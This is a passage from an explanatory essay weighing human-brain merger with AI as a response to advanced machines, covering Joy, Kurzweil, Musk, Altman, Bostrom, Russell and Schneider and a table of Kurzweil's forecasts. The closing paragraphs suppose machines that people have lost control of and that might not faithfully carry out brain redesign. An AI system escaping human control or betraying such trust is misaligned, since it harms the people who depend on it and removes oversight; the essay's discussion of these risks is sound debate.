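Joy wanted to slow the machines down rather than speed people up. He thought an arms race might be the greatest danger, and cited the atomic bomb as a warning. By his account, scientists began work on the bomb because they feared Hitler might build one first, but they continued after Germany's defeat mainly because the project had so much momentum. He pointed out that in 2000 no enemy was forcing anyone to build superior robots, and that people were doing it out of habit, desire, competition and the pursuit of profit.

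Kurzweil objected that people still need new technology to cure diseases and end poverty. He also thought that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop progress altogether, and that a ban would drive research underground, where irresponsible people would continue it and responsible ones could not develop defences. He was probably too pessimistic, since democracies have restricted human cloning without becoming dictatorships. But cloning people was never very profitable, and Joy himself expected commercial technologies to be much harder to police than weapons. Joy's favourite precedent, the 1972 convention on biological weapons, is also weaker than he thought, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them.

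Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular dangerous abilities and continue the rest of their work. They might agree, for instance, never to build microscopic machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and to make any self-copying microscopic machines get their instructions from a central source. However, Kurzweil thinks such methods will not work for advanced AI because nobody can control intelligence. His proposal therefore leaves out the technology that would make people obsolete. Joy's proposal covers AI, but he had no convincing way to enforce it.

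People can merge without anyone else's agreement, which is an advantage over a treaty. But each person who merges puts more pressure on others to do the same. The equipment is itself AI, so people who merge to keep up with AI also help pay for the development of the artificial minds that Joy wanted to limit.

### Musk, Altman and their critics

In the 2010s this argument became a reason to found companies. In 2016 Elon Musk said that people might become something like house cats to far more intelligent machines, suggested adding an electronic layer to the brain, and founded Neuralink. At a presentation in 2019, he said that even harmless AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them "go along for the ride". That is less than control, since a passenger doesn't steer. Joy had quoted Thoreau's remark about the railway: "We do not ride on the railroad;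 it rides upon us".

Musk thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, because people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, by speaking or moving their thumbs. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister disputed this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They calculated that people produce about 10 bits of information per second in tasks as different as typing, playing video games and memorising packs of cards. They suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead of a brain implant, since a faster connection will not raise that rate much if the limit lies in how fast people think.

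Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a broader version of the argument in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He thought the merger had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media determine how they feel. He expected conflict if people and machines remained two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, so he considered a merger probably the best outcome available. He wrote that it might involve electrodes or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. But befriending a chatbot gives a person no more control over it than people have over their phones, which were his example of machines controlling people. In January 2026 Altman and several co-founders announced Merge Labs, which hopes to connect brains with AI using molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. OpenAI was one of the investors.

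In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that implants will make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the same benefits by using a screen. The eyes already send the brain about 10 million bits per second, and the slow part is making sense of that data. To speed that up, engineers would have to improve almost the whole brain, which would amount to building a human-level artificial intelligence. He points out that anyone who had such an AI could run it on a computer outside the body, without surgery.

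Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggests in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere. He would rather design machines that remain uncertain about what people want and defer to them. This is a fair criticism of merger as a plan for a whole society, but it is less helpful to someone who cannot change how companies build their machines and has to decide whether to alter her own brain.

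Susan Schneider's doubts about whether a person would survive merging with chips also count against merger as a response to AI, since people who merged to keep up might kill themselves by doing so. She made this argument in a 2019 Financial Times article, under a headline describing merger with AI as suicide for the human mind.

Schneider's objection mostly doesn't apply to a device like Neuralink's, because the device leaves the brain in place. But the engineer with the ten hours of judgements had such a device and was a hundred times slower than a machine. She could catch up by letting artificial parts make the judgements too, but then the objection would apply in full.

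### Whether merger could arrive in time

Merger can help people keep up only if it arrives before the machines are far ahead. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil expected at the time of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that scientists would be able to scan a brain and re-create its processes in a computer by 2029, and would do so routinely by 2040. The other forecasts in the table come from Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and its jacket.

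| Development | Kurzweil's forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human intelligence | By the end of the 2020s | AI is better than most people at many kinds of mental work, and experts disagree about how much remains |
| AI far exceeds people by almost every measure | During the 2030s | Not yet |
| Scientists scan a person's brain and run it on a computer | By 2029 | They have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain |
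| People connect their brains directly with AI and become a million times more intelligent | By 2045 | A few dozen paralysed volunteers can control computers with implants |

The forecasts for machines have held up much better than those for merger. In 2024 Kurzweil could already point to AI that wrote essays, passed bar exams and turned ordinary English into computer code. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. People use them by typing and talking, and building them did not require brain implants. Meanwhile, the neuroscientists in the 2025 survey on memory did not expect the first emulation of a human brain until about 2125.

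Even if everything happened on Kurzweil's schedule, people would live alongside superior machines for up to fifteen years before they could fully merge with them. He expects those machines to help by making dramatic new interventions in the human body possible during the 2030s. They might well do that, perhaps by condensing a century of progress in neuroscience into a decade.

To merge, people would have to trust machines far more intelligent than themselves to redesign their brains. If people had already lost control of the machines, they could not count on them to do this faithfully, or at all. If people still had control, they would have kept it for years with ordinary brains, so they would not need to merge to stay in charge, though they might still want to merge to find work or live longer.
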